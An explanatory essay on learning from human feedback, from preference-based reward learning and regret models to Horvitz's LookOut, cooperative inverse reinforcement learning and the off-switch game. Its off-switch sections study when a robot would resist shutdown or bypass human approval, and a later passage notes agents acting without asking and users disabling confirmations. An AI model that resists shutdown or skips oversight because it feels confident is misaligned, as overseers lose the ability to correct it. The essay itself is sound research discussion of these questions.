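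In another experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the same volley repeated endlessly. The reward model had learned only from early, clumsy play and captured only part of the true reward. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent learns.

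Crayons users also did better when they checked the classifier often and corrected the mistakes they saw. However, the Pong comparisons came from the oracle, which could not change its goal or learn from watching. The Pong result therefore gives a separate reason for repeated feedback, since a learner can start doing things that earlier feedback did not cover. Brochu's shortcut of ignoring settings the artist won't want is also risky here, because the agent may exploit whatever the reward model overrates.

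### What the 2017 paper took from earlier work

Christiano and colleagues cite the 2008 Picbreeder paper, Brochu's 2010 paper and two others in a single sentence, as examples of optimising for human preferences outside reinforcement learning. They discuss TAMER and COACH at more length. They consider COACH infeasible for Atari games that need thousands of hours of experience, because its agent learns only while the trainer is giving feedback. TAMER learns a reward function, but they note that it did so in much simpler settings. They don't cite Brochu's 2007 paper, the 2014 survey of interactive machine learning, or any of the work on Crayons, CueFlik, Cobot or Sophie's Kitchen.

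"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" differs from the work it cites mainly in scale. Its experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's but less than ten times as much human time, because people compared short clips instead of whole trajectories. The paper describes these technical differences carefully, but it contains much less about what earlier researchers had learned about users.

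For example, Christiano and colleagues report that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Brochu and colleagues had made the same point in 2010, explaining that rating scales differ between people, drift over time and depend too heavily on the first few examples. Christiano and colleagues cite that paper, but present this finding as their own observation, so it is unclear whether they took the idea from earlier work or rediscovered it.

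Christiano and colleagues dealt with fatigue by paying people, as Lehman and Miikkulainen had done. Brochu's users began to give up after about 20 rounds, whereas the contractors compared hundreds or thousands of pairs. Paid contractors may keep going without staying attentive, however. On most Atari games, their 5,500 comparisons were often about as useful as 3,300 from the oracle. Christiano and colleagues suggest mistakes, disagreement between contractors and an uneven pace of work as possible reasons for the difference. They do not mention tiredness, and the published results don't compare early answers with late ones.

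They also did not test pairs against a larger gallery, although Brochu's users had complained about pairs. This was probably a reasonable choice, since people choosing between pairs had viewed the fewest animations, and watching clips takes much of a labeller's time. The wish for direct control is more relevant. When the researchers asked contractors to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot called Ant was standing upright, human feedback significantly outperformed the oracle. This short instruction had evidently helped the robot, but it could reach the reward model only through hundreds of separate choices.

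Christiano and colleagues found that people need some time just to understand what is happening in a very short clip, while for longer clips the time they take grows roughly in proportion to the length. They therefore looked for the shortest clips that people could judge without wasting time working out the situation. The reward model also learned much more from a comparison of two clips than from a comparison of two single frames.

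### Regret: judging decisions instead of summed reward

The contractors' instructions for judging clips included "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". This instruction fits the Bradley–Terry formula, which adds up only the reward within each clip. But people may also consider where the agent started and where it is heading. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who include both of TAMER's designers, argue that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best possible ones.

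Their example is an agent that loses one point for every step it takes before reaching a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, though most people would surely choose the first.

When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

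$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

where V* is the total reward that the agent could still earn by acting as well as possible. Suppose that the agent starts five steps from the goal, so V* is −5. After two steps towards the goal, V* is −3, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After two steps away, V* is −7, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With regret in place of summed reward, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the first clip a 98% chance of being chosen.

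The models can also predict preferences for opposite clips. Knox and colleagues describe one car speeding towards a wall and another that avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first car has the higher summed reward because it hasn't hit anything yet, while the second has lost points for the scrape. Where chance affects the result, the full regret model scores the decision rather than the outcome, so buying a lottery ticket is still a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

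To study how people choose, Knox and colleagues taught them a game in which a delivery van earns or loses money on a grid of roads. They analysed 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Even when pairs of clips had the same difference in summed reward, people's choices depended on how much each van's prospects had improved or worsened. The regret model also predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing.

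These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people chose. Regret is the better of the two descriptions, but it leaves most of the variation in people's choices unexplained. The participants had learned exactly how much money each event was worth, and the researchers removed those who misunderstood the game, so an ordinary labeller may be worse at recognising the best route. When Knox and colleagues trained policies on these preferences, regret led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model with about 20 to 90 preferences. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving.

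Summed reward has another weakness when tasks can end early. If the reward for every step rises by two points, both clips in the example gain four points and the predicted choice doesn't change. But each step now earns a point instead of losing one, so the agent collects the most reward by never reaching the goal. This is another positive circuit, and comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal it.

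Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing early endings from their tasks. The 2017 paper cites Knox and Stone's 2013 study of continuous tasks but gives a different reason for the change: an early ending would reveal information about the task that should come only from human feedback. The published record therefore doesn't show that they took the idea from Knox and Stone.

### Replies to the regret model

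In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for why methods based on summed reward work so well even if people judge by regret. When developers fit the standard formula to choices based on regret, the numbers they get are approximately optimal advantages, which are zero for the best action in each situation and negative for any other. In the example with the goal, a step towards it gets 0 and a step away gets −2. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards still heads for the goal, because 0 is the highest reward available and only the best actions get it.

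This works only if the predicted advantages are accurate. If the model mistakenly gives 0.1 to every step around a loop, the steps add up to a positive total. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the action with the highest predicted advantage at each step, much as TAMER does with predicted reward.

A more serious objection is that the regret model assumes people know what the best behaviour would be. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving by the left edge will reappear on the right, close to the treasure, so they prefer a clip in which it goes left. In fact the left edge is a dead end. An agent that has an accurate model of the grid, and is designed to assume the person has the same model, will infer that the person values the left edge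 for its own sake.

Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the reward within the clip plus the reward the person expects to follow. The learner estimates these two parts separately, so a person's mistaken belief about the left edge affects the expectation but not the goal. They prove that this method recovers the person's goals if, among other conditions, people rank clips by the futures they imagine following them.

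They also cite the 2017 robotics results as a sign that people consider future reward, because the learned reward function seemed to reward behaviour that usually leads to high reward later. But Christiano and colleagues made that remark about agents trained on 1,400 comparisons from the oracle, which compared clips only by the reward within them. The Enduro result is better evidence, because the contractors rewarded progress towards passing a car even though they were told to judge only what they saw.

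Most work on learning from preferences still uses the standard assumption of summed reward, as Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) note in *SP3O*. They agree that people may not know the best policy, and suggest that people instead estimate how well the policy they are watching would do if it carried on. That seems easier, since a labeller who has just watched a robot stumble can guess that it is about to fall. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores the reverse approach of getting people to judge in the way the algorithm assumes.

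For language models, the choice between summed reward and regret often makes no difference. Both predict the same preference if two clips start in the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Two complete answers to a single question meet these conditions, but two replies in the middle of a conversation do not, because the user will respond. A chatbot that asks what the user meant may look less helpful than one that guesses, even if its question would lead to a much better answer on the next turn. A labeller who sees only the two replies has to decide whether to give the question credit for that later answer.

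## When a machine should act, ask or wait: LookOut and the off-switch game

The contractors who compared clips of robots had set aside time to answer questions, but someone reading email or running a warehouse has other things to do. A system that helps them has to decide whether a question is worth the interruption. HCI researchers studied this decision in the 1990s, while arguing about whether software should act on its own. Alignment researchers came to it in 2016 because they worried that a machine might stop people from switching it off.

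### The Shneiderman–Maes debate

In 1997 Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated the future of interfaces at two conferences, Intelligent User Interfaces and CHI. Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces that let people point at things on a screen, see the result at once and reverse it. Maes built software agents, programs that learn a person's interests and act on them without waiting for a command.

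Shneiderman and Maes (1997) published excerpts from the debates in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*. Shneiderman argued that people can take responsibility for what a computer does only if they can predict it. He showed a display of 4,700 young offenders' cases, plotted by age and the number of days until a decision on treatment. Some unexpected lines of dots turned out to be groups of people arrested in the same drug raids. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern a person might notice at a glance. According to the CHI 97 press release (1997), his side believed that most people want "control and a sense of accomplishment".

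Maes replied that people have too much to keep track of and will have to delegate some of it. She said she wouldn't repair her own car even if it had a perfect interface for fixing the engine. One of her laboratory's agents sold second-hand CDs. Its owner could tell it to ask for $12, accept no less than $9, and wait most of two months before lowering the price.

Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the title of their debate suggests. Maes said that agents need a good direct-manipulation interface as well, and that users must never feel out of control. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", agreeing that adaptive algorithms could be useful below the surface if the visible behaviour stayed predictable. Maes also said that she worked on tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page. Shneiderman pointed to evidence that operators in cockpits and nuclear control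 rooms will switch off an automatic system they can't predict, even when it might have helped them.

In *User Interface Goals, AI Opportunities*, Lieberman (2009) later objected that ordinary software is often unpredictable too. Few people can say exactly where Microsoft Word will put a picture they insert. Lieberman thought reasonable behaviour was a better standard than predictability for complex interfaces. That seems right, but a designer still needs some way to work out what is reasonable.

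### LookOut's rule for acting and asking

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research argued that agents often guessed badly, ignored the consequences of being wrong, acted at the wrong moment and gave people too few ways to guide or correct them. The paper proposes twelve principles, including asking the user about important uncertainties, making the service easy to start or stop, and doing less when unsure.

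Horvitz tested these ideas in LookOut, an assistant for Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. When a user opened a message proposing lunch on Thursday, LookOut could find the date, open the calendar and fill in an appointment for the user to edit. If it couldn't identify a time, it showed the most relevant day, week or month instead of guessing an hour. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability, p, that the user would want the calendar.

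Whether LookOut should act depends on p and on how good or bad each outcome would be. Horvitz rated outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose they have these utilities:

| | User wants to schedule | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut acts | 1 | 0 |
| LookOut waits | 0.4 | 1 |

Waiting still earns 0.4 when the user wants an appointment, because they can make it by hand. The expected utility of each choice is

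$$\text{act} = p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p, \qquad \text{wait} = 0.4p + (1-p) = 1 - 0.6p$$

The two are equal when 1.6p = 1, so LookOut should act only if p is above 0.625. For any four utilities, the threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{u(\text{wait, no goal}) - u(\text{act, no goal})}{[u(\text{wait, no goal}) - u(\text{act, no goal})] + [u(\text{act, goal}) - u(\text{wait, goal})]}$$

The numerator is the harm done by an unwanted action, and the second bracket in the denominator is the benefit of a wanted one. Here the harm is 1 and the benefit is 0.6, so LookOut should hold back at p = 0.6, even though the user probably wants an appointment.

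The threshold depends on the circumstances. If the user is in a hurry, having to make the appointment by hand might be worth only 0.1, which lowers the threshold to 0.53. On a larger screen, an unwanted calendar covers less of what the user is reading. If that raises the utility of an unwanted action from 0 to 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.45. The threshold rises when the user is concentrating deeply on another task, because unwanted actions are then worse.

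LookOut could also ask. Suppose asking has a utility of 0.8 if the user wants an appointment, since answering takes a moment, and 0.7 if they don't. If p is the probability that the user wants one, the expected utility of asking is 0.7 + 0.1p.

| Probability that the user wants an appointment | Wait | Ask | Act | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.30 | Wait |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.60 | Ask |
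| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.90 | Act |

LookOut now has two thresholds instead of one. It should wait when p is below about 0.43, act when p is above about 0.78, and ask in between. But if the user is so busy that any question is worth only 0.5, LookOut should never ask, because the better of acting and waiting is always worth at least 0.625.

The calculation is easy, but the utilities are hard to get. LookOut had default utilities that users could change, and it also let them set the two thresholds directly. Few people could say how bad an unwanted calendar is on a scale from 0 to 1. A threshold is easier to adjust, since someone who finds that LookOut steps in too often can raise it. The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. If users want an appointment only half the time when the classifier gives a probability of 0.8, LookOut will act too often however carefully they choose the utilities.

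### Timing, and the Office Assistant

An offer of help can come too early, even when the user wants it. Horvitz recorded how long several people spent on a message before opening the calendar, and found that they took longer over longer messages, up to a limit. LookOut therefore delayed its offers according to the length of the message, and could learn an individual's timing from their behaviour. After asking a question, it waited longer for an answer when it estimated that the user was more likely to want help. If the user ignored the question, LookOut made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Horvitz compared the intended manner to that of a "courteous butler".

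The paper doesn't test whether people scheduled meetings faster with LookOut or felt less interrupted. Shneiderman had ended the 1997 debate by asking designers for such measurements. The timing data support delaying an offer, but they don't show that the rule as a whole made people better off.

Horvitz and colleagues' Lumiere project (1998) estimated from people's actions whether they needed help with a spreadsheet. It influenced the Office Assistant, the animated paperclip in Office 97 known as Clippy, but the product used simpler rules to decide when to appear. Typing "Dear" could prompt an offer of help with a letter. Someone who has written hundreds of letters probably doesn't want that help and would find the interruption a nuisance, so Horvitz's rule would have kept the paperclip off the screen. Microsoft turned the Assistant off by default in 2001 and later removed it. Because the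 Assistant didn't follow Horvitz's rule, its failure is poor evidence against deciding by expected utility, though it does show how much people resent help offered without regard for the nuisance of being interrupted.

Many of the 1999 principles survive in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019). Horvitz wrote it with several others, including Saleema Amershi, who had worked on CueFlik. Under its 18 guidelines, designers should time services to suit the user's situation, make them easy to dismiss and correct, and limit them when the system is unsure of the user's goal. For the paper, 49 design practitioners checked the guidelines against 20 AI products. The guidelines are easier to apply than the 1999 rule because they need no probabilities or utilities, but designers can't use them to work out whether a particular question is worth asking.

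### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Horvitz's rule starts with utilities that someone has already supplied. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked how a robot should behave when it doesn't know what people value. They modelled the problem as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on the human's preferences, which only the human knows at the start. Fisac and colleagues' pedagogic human and pragmatic robot also play a game of this kind.

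Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, assuming they act more or less optimally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give two reasons why this isn't enough. A robot that adopts the reward function of someone who wants coffee will try to get coffee for itself, when it should bring that person some. And a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because they never show the robot where they keep the spare supplies.

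Their main example shows why a person might deliberately act less efficiently. A woman values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Before it watches her, the robot considers every division of value between the two items equally likely.

| Her demonstration | Worth to her | What the robot makes | Worth to her |
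|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 |

If the human makes what she likes best, the robot learns that she prefers staples but not how slight her preference is. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 and gains 4.10. Both do better when the human teaches and the robot learns, so nobody has to program either behaviour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated robots learning to navigate a grid, with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. The robots learned more from demonstrations designed to be informative than from ones that collected the most reward. No people took part, so the experiment shows what good teaching could achieve, not how people teach. Ho and colleagues' study of people training virtual dogs is better evidence of how people teach, and it found that trainers often praised steps that did not lead to the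 goal. The theory of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assumes that the human and the robot can agree on a strategy in advance, which they accept is infeasible in reality.

### The off-switch game

The same team then applied this approach to switching a robot off. A robot may resist even without a survival instinct because, as Stuart Russell, one of the team, put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Being switched off will usually prevent a robot from achieving whatever goal it has.

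*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose objective is to do whatever is best for a human, but which is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Switching itself off is worth 0, and acting at once is worth

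$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$$

If the robot waits for a human who always judges correctly, the good plan goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains 4 by leaving the decision to the human, because it learns from the decision whether the plan is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The result depends on the human responding to the plan's value. If the off switch worked at random, the robot could not gain by waiting.

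People do make mistakes. If the human misjudges either kind of plan at rate e, waiting is worth

$$0.6 \times (1-e) \times 10 - 0.4 \times e \times 10 = 6 - 10e$$

This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4. In this example, the robot would be wrong 40% of the time if it always acted, so it should defer to anyone who is wrong less often. A robot that is 99% sure of its plan should defer only to someone who is wrong less than 1% of the time.

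Ignoring people is sensible when the robot's confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school, which shouldn't offer its passenger a large red off switch. But a robot that is wrongly certain has the same reason to ignore people, and a mistaken robot is the one they most need to stop. The researchers warn that overconfident agents will be hard to correct. Making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies isn't a good solution. In their simulations, such robots produced less value, and the loss was greater when they had more actions to choose from.

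In the researchers' own model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which is a more optimistic assumption than a fixed error rate. With one setting, a person would misjudge a plan worth plus or minus 10 about 12% of the time, and a plan worth plus or minus 1 about 45% of the time. This pattern may fit someone choosing between familiar options. But when engineers judge a plan for a national power grid, the most important decisions could also be the hardest to understand, so the engineers might make the most mistakes on those.

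### What an interruption costs

The off-switch game has no penalty for taking up the human's attention. Suppose we subtract 1 point whenever the human checks a plan. Waiting is then worth 5 − 10e, and beats acting only when e is below 0.3. If the penalty is 4 points, even a perfect judge isn't worth consulting. The robot that was 99% sure would gain only 0.1 of a point from a perfect judge, so it shouldn't ask if the penalty is larger than that.

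This makes the off-switch game look very much like LookOut's rule. With p as the probability that the plan is good, e as the human's error rate and c as the cost of the interruption, the three choices are worth

$$\text{act} = 20p - 10, \qquad \text{wait for the human} = 10p - 10e - c, \qquad \text{switch off} = 0$$

Consulting the human is best when p lies between e + c/10 and 1 − e − c/10.

| Human's error rate | Cost of interruption | Range of p in which the robot should consult |
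|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 1 | None |

The first row is the theorem for a rational human. It corresponds to Horvitz's middle band, which covers every probability when questions are free and answers are perfect.

The off-switch game treats asking for permission and leaving the off switch connected as one action. Asking takes up a person's attention, while leaving the switch connected usually doesn't. A robot could keep working without asking and still let anyone stop it. When people are busy, the robot therefore has reason to ask less often, but not to disable the switch. Asking less often does make the human a less reliable safeguard, because someone who isn't consulted has to notice the problem first.

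Horvitz's framework doesn't explain why a system would keep its off switch. LookOut let users dismiss it because Horvitz designed it that way, and it had no action that could remove the button. The rule also doesn't account for people changing their behaviour to teach the system. Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026) call it myopic in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, because it counts only the immediate consequences of an action. Under the rule, for example, LookOut shouldn't ask when p is 0.3, even if the answer would spare the user fifty wrong guesses later. A learner that plans ahead could justify asking, but it could also justify asking too often unless it counted [the growing annoyance of being asked](annoyance).

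### Common ancestors

Neither of the two papers by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which list 26 and 13 references respectively, cites Horvitz. Both cite *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), which cites Horvitz's Lumiere project, so a reader could follow the citations from the off-switch game to Horvitz in two steps.

Fern and colleagues' assistant infers a user's hidden goal and takes whatever action has the lowest expected cost, including doing nothing. They applied it to records of people opening and saving files among 226 folders. In simulations with those records, it reduced the average number of clicks per file to 1.23, from 1.37 with an earlier predictor. Unlike Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, they assumed that the user pays no attention to the assistant and so has no reason to teach it.

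The resemblance between LookOut and the off-switch game is weak evidence of rediscovery, because both apply much older ideas from decision theory. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem with the standard result that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off in expectation. Neglect of earlier work is clearer in the off-switch paper's treatment of interruptions. The theorem relies on questions placing no burden on the person, and the paper doesn't test what happens when they do, although Horvitz had made that burden central in 1999. This simplification was reasonable for studying a robot's incentives, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the result to design an assistant.

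Gori and colleagues later described both Horvitz's rule and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as special cases of a general game between a user and an assistant. This game is usually too hard to solve, so designers still have to choose which simplifications to make.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds explicit costs for asking and overseeing. Tong also gives the robot knowledge that the human lacks. In the main example, a warehouse robot's sensors show that a shelf is about to collapse. Fetching an item from it would be worth −840 to the operator, compared with +430 from a sound shelf. The operator can't see the damage and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she values the plan at

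$$0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49$$

The operator would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking would lose the robot 100 points and gain it nothing, so it pulls down the shelf without asking. But if the robot asks only when it knows of a hazard, and the operator understands this, she treats the question as a warning and stops the robot. The example is theoretical, but it suggests a practical problem. If a system asks for approval of everything, people have no reason to treat any one request as a warning.

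### Agents that ask for clarification or approval

AI agents that edit files and run commands have made these decisions routine. Ou (2026), in a blog post on how such agents handle approval, reports that most now sort actions by risk, allowing safe ones automatically and asking about dangerous ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has lists of actions to allow, deny or ask about. These lists are close to LookOut's three choices, but they depend mainly on how much harm an action could do and leave out the probability that the user wants it. An agent may therefore ask about a deletion the user has just requested, yet make a harmless but unwanted change without asking.

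Ou also reports that some users altered Anthropic's desktop program to bypass its confirmations. In the off-switch game, the danger is that the robot will disable human oversight, but here the users disabled it themselves, presumably because they thought the protection wasn't worth the interruptions.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise Claude Code. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from granting permission to watching and stepping in, which corresponds to the robot carrying on but leaving its off switch connected. People who stay for 750 sessions may differ from those who leave, so the figures don't prove that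 experience changed anyone's habits. They also don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of the stops it initiated, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% were to seek approval. Anthropic takes the increase with complexity as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that it may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong time. A further source of error is that Claude, the model that runs in Claude Code, classified the reasons for its own stops.

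The best time to ask depends on the question. PulseAugur's *AI agent clarification timing is task-dependent, study finds*, a summary of research on agents doing long tasks, reports that clarifying the goal loses most of its value once an agent has done 10% of the work, while clarifying the inputs stays useful until about halfway. An agent writing a report should find out whether it is for investors or staff before it starts, but can wait longer to ask which of two spreadsheets to use. The researchers found that current leading models don't consistently ask within these periods.

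LookOut's delay doesn't carry over to such agents. It gave people time to finish reading a message, and nothing was lost while LookOut waited. Each step an agent takes toward the wrong goal adds work that will have to be discarded, and by the time the agent asks, the person who set the task may be doing something else.

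## Robots that ask too many questions and users who want to give reasons

Even a learner that asks at a convenient moment depends on people being willing and able to answer. Active learning research has usually taken this for granted. Researchers test such learners with an oracle, an idealised labeller who answers every question correctly, without tiring or wanting to say more. In most tests the oracle is a program that looks up the right label. People are slower and make more mistakes, but they also know things that a label can't express.

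### Four ways to teach Simon

Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, replaced the program with 24 people. Each taught four concepts to Simon, a robot with a humanoid upper body, using 24 paper cutouts that differed in colour, shape and size. A concept was an arrangement of two pieces. A "house", for example, was a pink triangle above a square, whatever the size of either piece or the colour of the square. The teacher put two pieces on the table and told Simon whether they were a house. The teacher could also test Simon by asking it to guess.

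One correct example of a house gives Simon six facts: the colour, shape and size of each of its two pieces. Each fact may or may not matter, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 possible rules. Simon treats these rules as a committee, looks for an arrangement that counts as a house under half of them, and asks the teacher about it. Either answer eliminates half the rules, so six such questions leave only one. A teacher who chooses the examples can easily show Simon an example that eliminates no rules.

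Cakmak and colleagues compared four rules for when the robot Simon asked its teacher questions. Under the first it never asked, and under the second it asked after every labelled example. Under the third it asked only if the teacher's last example had taught it nothing, or if over 80% of the possible arrangements would teach it nothing. Under the fourth it asked only when the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?"

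| When Simon asked | People who taught the exact rule | Mean examples they needed | Simon's control (1–7) | Enjoyment (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 of 24 | 10.7 | 2.50 | 4.92 |
| After every example | 24 of 24 | 8.3 | 4.46 | 5.46 |
| Under certain conditions | 23 of 24 | 8.4 | 3.25 | 5.46 |
| When invited | 20 of 24 | 9.3 | 3.25 | 6.04 |

People taught much better when Simon asked questions. Part of the improvement may have come from practice, because everyone began with the version in which Simon asked none. Each version was also always paired with the same concept. The order of the three versions with questions varied, so practice matters less when comparing them. Cakmak and colleagues found no significant difference in learning between these three, which suggests that Simon could ask about half as many questions (3 per session instead of 6.5) without learning noticeably more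 slowly.

Some people disliked the constant questions. One said they "turned my brain off", and another "lost track of what I was trying to teach". Someone else found this version "really easy because I didn't have to think". The 2014 survey by Amershi and colleagues reports that the stream of questions weakened people's understanding of how the robot learned. The ratings show a loss of control with constant questions, but they don't show weaker understanding. People rated how clear an idea they had of what Simon knew on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings were 5.08 with constant questions, 5.17 with either kind of occasional question and 4.08 with none.

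According to the survey, people also preferred occasional questions to constant ones. That is true of the questions they invited, which they rated most enjoyable. When Simon decided when to ask, people rated the session exactly as enjoyable as one with constant questions. Two-thirds preferred inviting questions to letting Simon decide, but Cakmak and colleagues did not ask people to choose directly between occasional and constant questions. People seem to have cared more about who decided when Simon could ask than about how often it asked.

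### Questions that people ignored

The experimenters told people that they didn't have to do what Simon asked. People answered 79% of the questions when Simon asked constantly, 69% when it asked only under certain conditions and 66% when they had invited the questions. Cakmak and colleagues had instead expected people to answer a larger share of the questions when there were fewer of them.

The quality of the questions probably explains much of this. Simon could ask the teacher to replace only one piece at a time. To see an arrangement with both pieces changed, it first had to request an intermediate one, for which it often already had the answer. About 7% of its questions were uninformative in this way when it asked constantly, compared with 26% when it asked under certain conditions.

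When Simon asked constantly, people answered roughly 84% of its informative questions but only about 9% of the uninformative ones. When it asked under certain conditions, the figures were about 87% and 17%. Several people tested Simon on the arrangement it had asked them to label, found that it already gave the right answer and declined to label it. Unlike an oracle, which would have labelled everything, these people judged whether the question deserved an answer. However, they couldn't see that a seemingly pointless request might lead to a useful one.

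People were not as good at judging when to stop teaching. When Simon asked no questions, they estimated on average that it would get 88% of future arrangements right, but its actual score was 78%, so many of them stopped too early. When it asked questions, they slightly underestimated its score and kept teaching after it had learned the rule, so these sessions were not significantly shorter. Simon's questions helped people cover the possibilities, but nothing in its behaviour showed them when it had learned the rule.

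Cakmak and colleagues cite Horvitz's 1999 principles and call the version with conditional questions "mixed initiative", so they knew the earlier work on when software should interrupt. But their conditions depend only on what Simon still needs to learn, not on what the teacher is doing, so a robot could satisfy them and still interrupt a teacher's explanation.

### Helping people to answer

A badly presented question can produce a wrong label even from someone who wants to help. Rosenthal and Dey (2010), in *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data*, studied what a system should show people when it asks them for a label. It might describe the situation, give its own prediction, state how uncertain it is, or ask for further comments. In one study, people labelled recordings of their own activities. In another, people sorted a stranger's emails into folders and judged whether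 strangers at work could be interrupted, and the researchers compared their answers with what the strangers had said.

According to Amershi and colleagues, people labeled data most accurately when they saw enough context and the system's current prediction, but not its uncertainty. However, if people tend to accept the prediction, their labels will improve where the system is right but repeat its mistakes elsewhere. Labels are most useful when they correct those mistakes, so higher average accuracy doesn't settle whether a system should show its prediction.

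People may also want to know what their effort is for. Amershi and colleagues describe a study of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, in which users rated more films when they saw how much their ratings would help the community. They rated even more when the site described the benefit to people with similar tastes. An oracle would not need this information, because it doesn't help anyone choose the right label.

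The form of the question matters too. Cakmak later had 18 people teach Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a drink. Simon either performed a movement and asked whether it was correct, asked for a demonstration from a particular position, or asked about a feature of the task, such as whether it could pour from different heights. Thirteen people thought the questions about features were the smartest, and one said they showed that Simon understood the task "at a high level". The researchers had scripted the questions and used only one kind for each task, so the result may partly reflect those particular questions. The appeal of questions about features is still easy to understand, because an answer such as "the height doesn't matter" gives Simon a general fact that it would otherwise have to infer from several demonstrations.

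### Thirteen students and 122 emails

Simon's teachers could only label, test and, in one version, invite a question. *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2007) investigated what people would say if nothing restricted them. The researchers took 122 emails that an employee of the energy company Enron had sorted into four folders. Two learning algorithms predicted the folder for each email, and the researchers printed each prediction on paper with an explanation. Thirteen students without a background in computer science thought aloud as they read the printouts, and wrote or drew whatever they liked on them. The researchers used paper partly because people are more willing to criticise something that looks unfinished.

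The 2014 survey counts about 500 pieces of feedback, which includes every remark the researchers classified, even praise, jokes and confusion. People suggested a change in 161 of these remarks and criticised an explanation without proposing anything better in another 100. The researchers analysed these 261 remarks in more detail and identified 331 separate points about what the system should do differently.

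More than half of the points (53%) concerned which words or other features the system should use, and another 12% concerned how much weight a feature should get. One person thought that mistyped punctuation might be a sign of a personal email. Another wanted each reply to go into the same folder as the message it answered, which was impossible for algorithms that looked at one email at a time. Stumpf and colleagues estimated that existing algorithms could use 27% of the points without major changes, and another 24% if they had some common-sense knowledge, such as which words relate to business. The rest needed new research.

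The participants were also fallible. They disagreed with the predicted folder for 28% of the emails. They were right for 22% of all emails and wrong for 6%, judged by where the Enron employee had filed the message. For another 22%, both the participants and the system disagreed with the employee. Stumpf and colleagues suggest that the employee knew things nobody else could, and may occasionally have misfiled a message. A careful, sensible label from a stranger may therefore still not be what the user wanted.

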